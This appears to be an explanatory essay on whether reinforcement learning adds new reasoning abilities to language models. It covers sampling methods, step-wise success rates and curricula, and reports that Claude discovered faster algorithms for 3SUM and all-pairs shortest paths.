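The method therefore favours a beginning with one very probable continuation over a beginning with several less probable ones. Karan and Du expect this to help with reasoning, where a few early choices that look likely can leave the model without a good way to finish.

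Nobody can list every possible answer, so the computer approximates these probabilities by rewriting. It starts with a draft, picks a random point and writes a new ending from there. It always keeps the new version if it is sufficiently probable compared with the old one, and otherwise keeps it only some of the time. For instance, with α = 4 and endings sampled at a temperature of 1, the computer keeps a new version one time in eight if it is half as probable as the old one. The computer builds the answer in blocks and repeats the rewriting after adding each block.

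The method doesn't change the model's weights or use a program to check answers. Even so, Karan and Du report that it nearly matched or beat a standard form of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science questions. Its answers also stayed more varied, so it did much better than reinforcement learning when the models could make many attempts. Two of the three models tested were versions of Qwen2.5, and the third, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, had already received some post-training.

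This rewriting takes a lot of computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

Karan and Du's method helped much less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to AIME problems with a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. On 30 problems from 2025, the method scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for always choosing the most probable token. On 90 older problems, it scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling, while always choosing the most probable token scored 11.1%. More of its answers also stopped without a conclusion (22%, up from 12%) or got stuck repeating themselves (13%, up from 7%). Repetitive text is very predictable, so a method that favours probable text can easily favour repetition.

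These results suggest that changed sampling favours answers to which the base model assigns high probability, while reinforcement learning with a checker favours correct answers. In the earlier chess position with a trap, changed sampling would favour the trap, but a checker that could identify the best move would reward the model for avoiding it. Reinforcement learning can therefore correct errors that the model shares with the people who wrote its training text, as long as the model produces the right answer at least occasionally.

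### Building long solutions from short ones

*Power-SMC* describes reinforcement learning as concentrating a model's output on texts that "already had nonzero probability". This is true, but it rules out almost no texts, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, including proofs that nobody has thought of. The important quantity is the number of attempts the base model would need to produce the same texts.

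Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it was too unreliable to complete the solution in a practical number of attempts. Whether the training drew out an existing ability or added a new one therefore depends on whether we judge ability by single steps or whole solutions.

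*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) supports the second position with a theoretical argument and experiments. It reports that reinforcement learning on simple tasks a base model can already solve enables the model to build complex chains of reasoning it did not produce before.

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper, argued that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve if training runs long enough. This can be consistent with the findings of Yue and colleagues, who studied existing training methods and called for larger-scale training. A short run may mostly strengthen solutions the model already finds, while a longer run may give it time to combine them.

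The order of the training problems could matter as well. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model could learn something new from the problems it can't yet solve, but it has no successful attempts at them to learn from. A curriculum is a planned sequence of training problems, often from easy to hard. In the example with 50% accuracy per step, the model solves a five-step problem 3% of the time, often enough to learn from. If practice on such problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will solve ten-step problems 60% of the time instead of 0.1%, so it can learn from those too.

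The same paper proposes testing the two views by giving the base model and the trained model the same large number of attempts. If the trained model does better with one attempt but no better with many, training has mostly made existing solutions more frequent. If it solves problems that the base model didn't solve in that many attempts, its range has grown. The answer can still depend on the number of attempts, as the 20-step example shows.

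Even if reinforcement learning adds abilities, it depends heavily on what the model has already learned from prediction. Byrnes estimates that a network with random weights has practically no chance of writing a difficult proof, so it would never produce a success to reward. Prediction raises that chance enough that trial and error can work.

### The refutation of two hardness hypotheses

One of the clearest cases of an AI system going beyond known results concerns two old problems in computer science. The first, *3SUM*, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list (−8, −4, 1, 2, 7), for example, −8 + 1 + 7 = 0. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. The second, *all-pairs shortest paths*, is to find the length of the shortest route between every pair of places in a network. The standard method takes about *n*³ steps for *n*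 places.

Decades of work had made both methods only slightly faster, without lowering the exponents 2 and 3. Many computer scientists hypothesized that nobody could lower them, and used these hypotheses to argue that other problems were hard. Their proofs, called reductions, showed that a fast method for one of those problems would yield a fast method for 3SUM or shortest paths.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproves both hypotheses with algorithms that take about *n*^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and *n*^2.9995 for shortest paths. Ignoring any extra overhead, the 3SUM algorithm would save less than 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers, and would halve the number of steps only on a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The result matters because it shows that the exponents can be lowered at all.

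Both algorithms rely on a new way to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Take a table with *N* rows of *D* numbers, where *D* is much smaller than *N*, and another with *N* columns of *D* numbers. Their product is a table with *N*² entries. Each entry combines one row with one column and takes about *D* operations to compute directly. Suppose we want only *N*²/√*D* of the entries.

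- Computing those entries one by one takes about *N*²√*D* operations.
- Computing the whole table with the best methods takes slightly more than *N*² operations.
- The new algorithm takes about *N*²/*D*^0.063 operations, fewer than one for each entry in the whole table.

The algorithm adapts Don Coppersmith's 1982 method, which uses an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. It skips operations needed only for unwanted entries. This wouldn't work well with most fast methods for multiplying matrices, but the structure of Schönhage's identity makes it possible. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success.

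Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm that refutes the hypotheses. The two researchers then worked to understand the algorithm, simplified and strengthened it, extended it to other problems, and clarified the explanation. Claude also checked the paper's main results with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof.

The result also relied on a lot of earlier human work. Researchers had already proved the reductions connecting 3SUM and shortest paths to this kind of matrix product, and had mostly used them as evidence that the matrix problem was hard. Once Claude found a fast way to solve that problem, the same reductions, with small changes, gave faster algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems.

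In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different algorithm for 3SUM with whole numbers. It uses simple subtraction tricks instead of matrix multiplication, and the whole solution takes about five pages. The paper also refuted a related hypothesis about finding larger odd numbers of entries that add up to zero. A fairly simple solution had therefore existed all along, though it must have helped Chan and colleagues to know that the 3SUM hypothesis was false.

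In the same autumn, AI systems also proved the Riemann hypothesis, VP ≠ VNP (an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP) and the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers.

### Which ceilings the new proofs rule out

The proofs show that a system built on text prediction can go beyond what people already know. Claude found an algorithm that specialists had not found in decades of work on these problems, and Lean verified the main results.

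The algorithm draws on work from the early 1980s, but so do the human attempts that failed. Even if Claude only combined old ideas, a model could evidently learn more from the data than the people who wrote it knew, since the published literature contained the parts needed to disprove a belief that much of it supported.

The result also shows that such systems can overcome a mistake shared by many researchers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many in their field had come to regard the central matrix problem, restated as a question about networks, as one of the most reliably hard. A model that reproduced the most common expert opinion would have ruled out a much faster algorithm. Such mistakes are easier to correct in mathematics than in history or politics, because a system can test an idea with a proof checker instead of relying on what most people believe.

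The proofs don't refute Silver and Sutton's narrower claim that imitating people is not by itself enough for superhuman ability in many areas. Claude also learned through reinforcement learning, and nobody can tell from the finished algorithm how much of the work depended on that training. Raschka adds another factor, the *harness*, which is the software around a model that lets it use what it has learned. A good harness lets the model run programs, check its work and try again without changing the underlying predictor.

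A more direct test would give a strong base model, with no reinforcement learning, the literature on 3SUM from before October 2026. The model would make a very large number of attempts, and Lean would check each one. A success would show that prediction had made the discovery possible without reinforcement learning, although Lean would still have selected the correct attempt. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with a thousand times as many attempts.

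We would also need to decide what text the base model may learn from. Public text now includes proofs and chains of reasoning written by models trained with reinforcement learning. A new base model can learn from their discoveries just by predicting this text, much as a distilled model learns from a stronger one. So even if a model could not reach these results by predicting human writing, next-token prediction on a wider range of text may not have the same limit.
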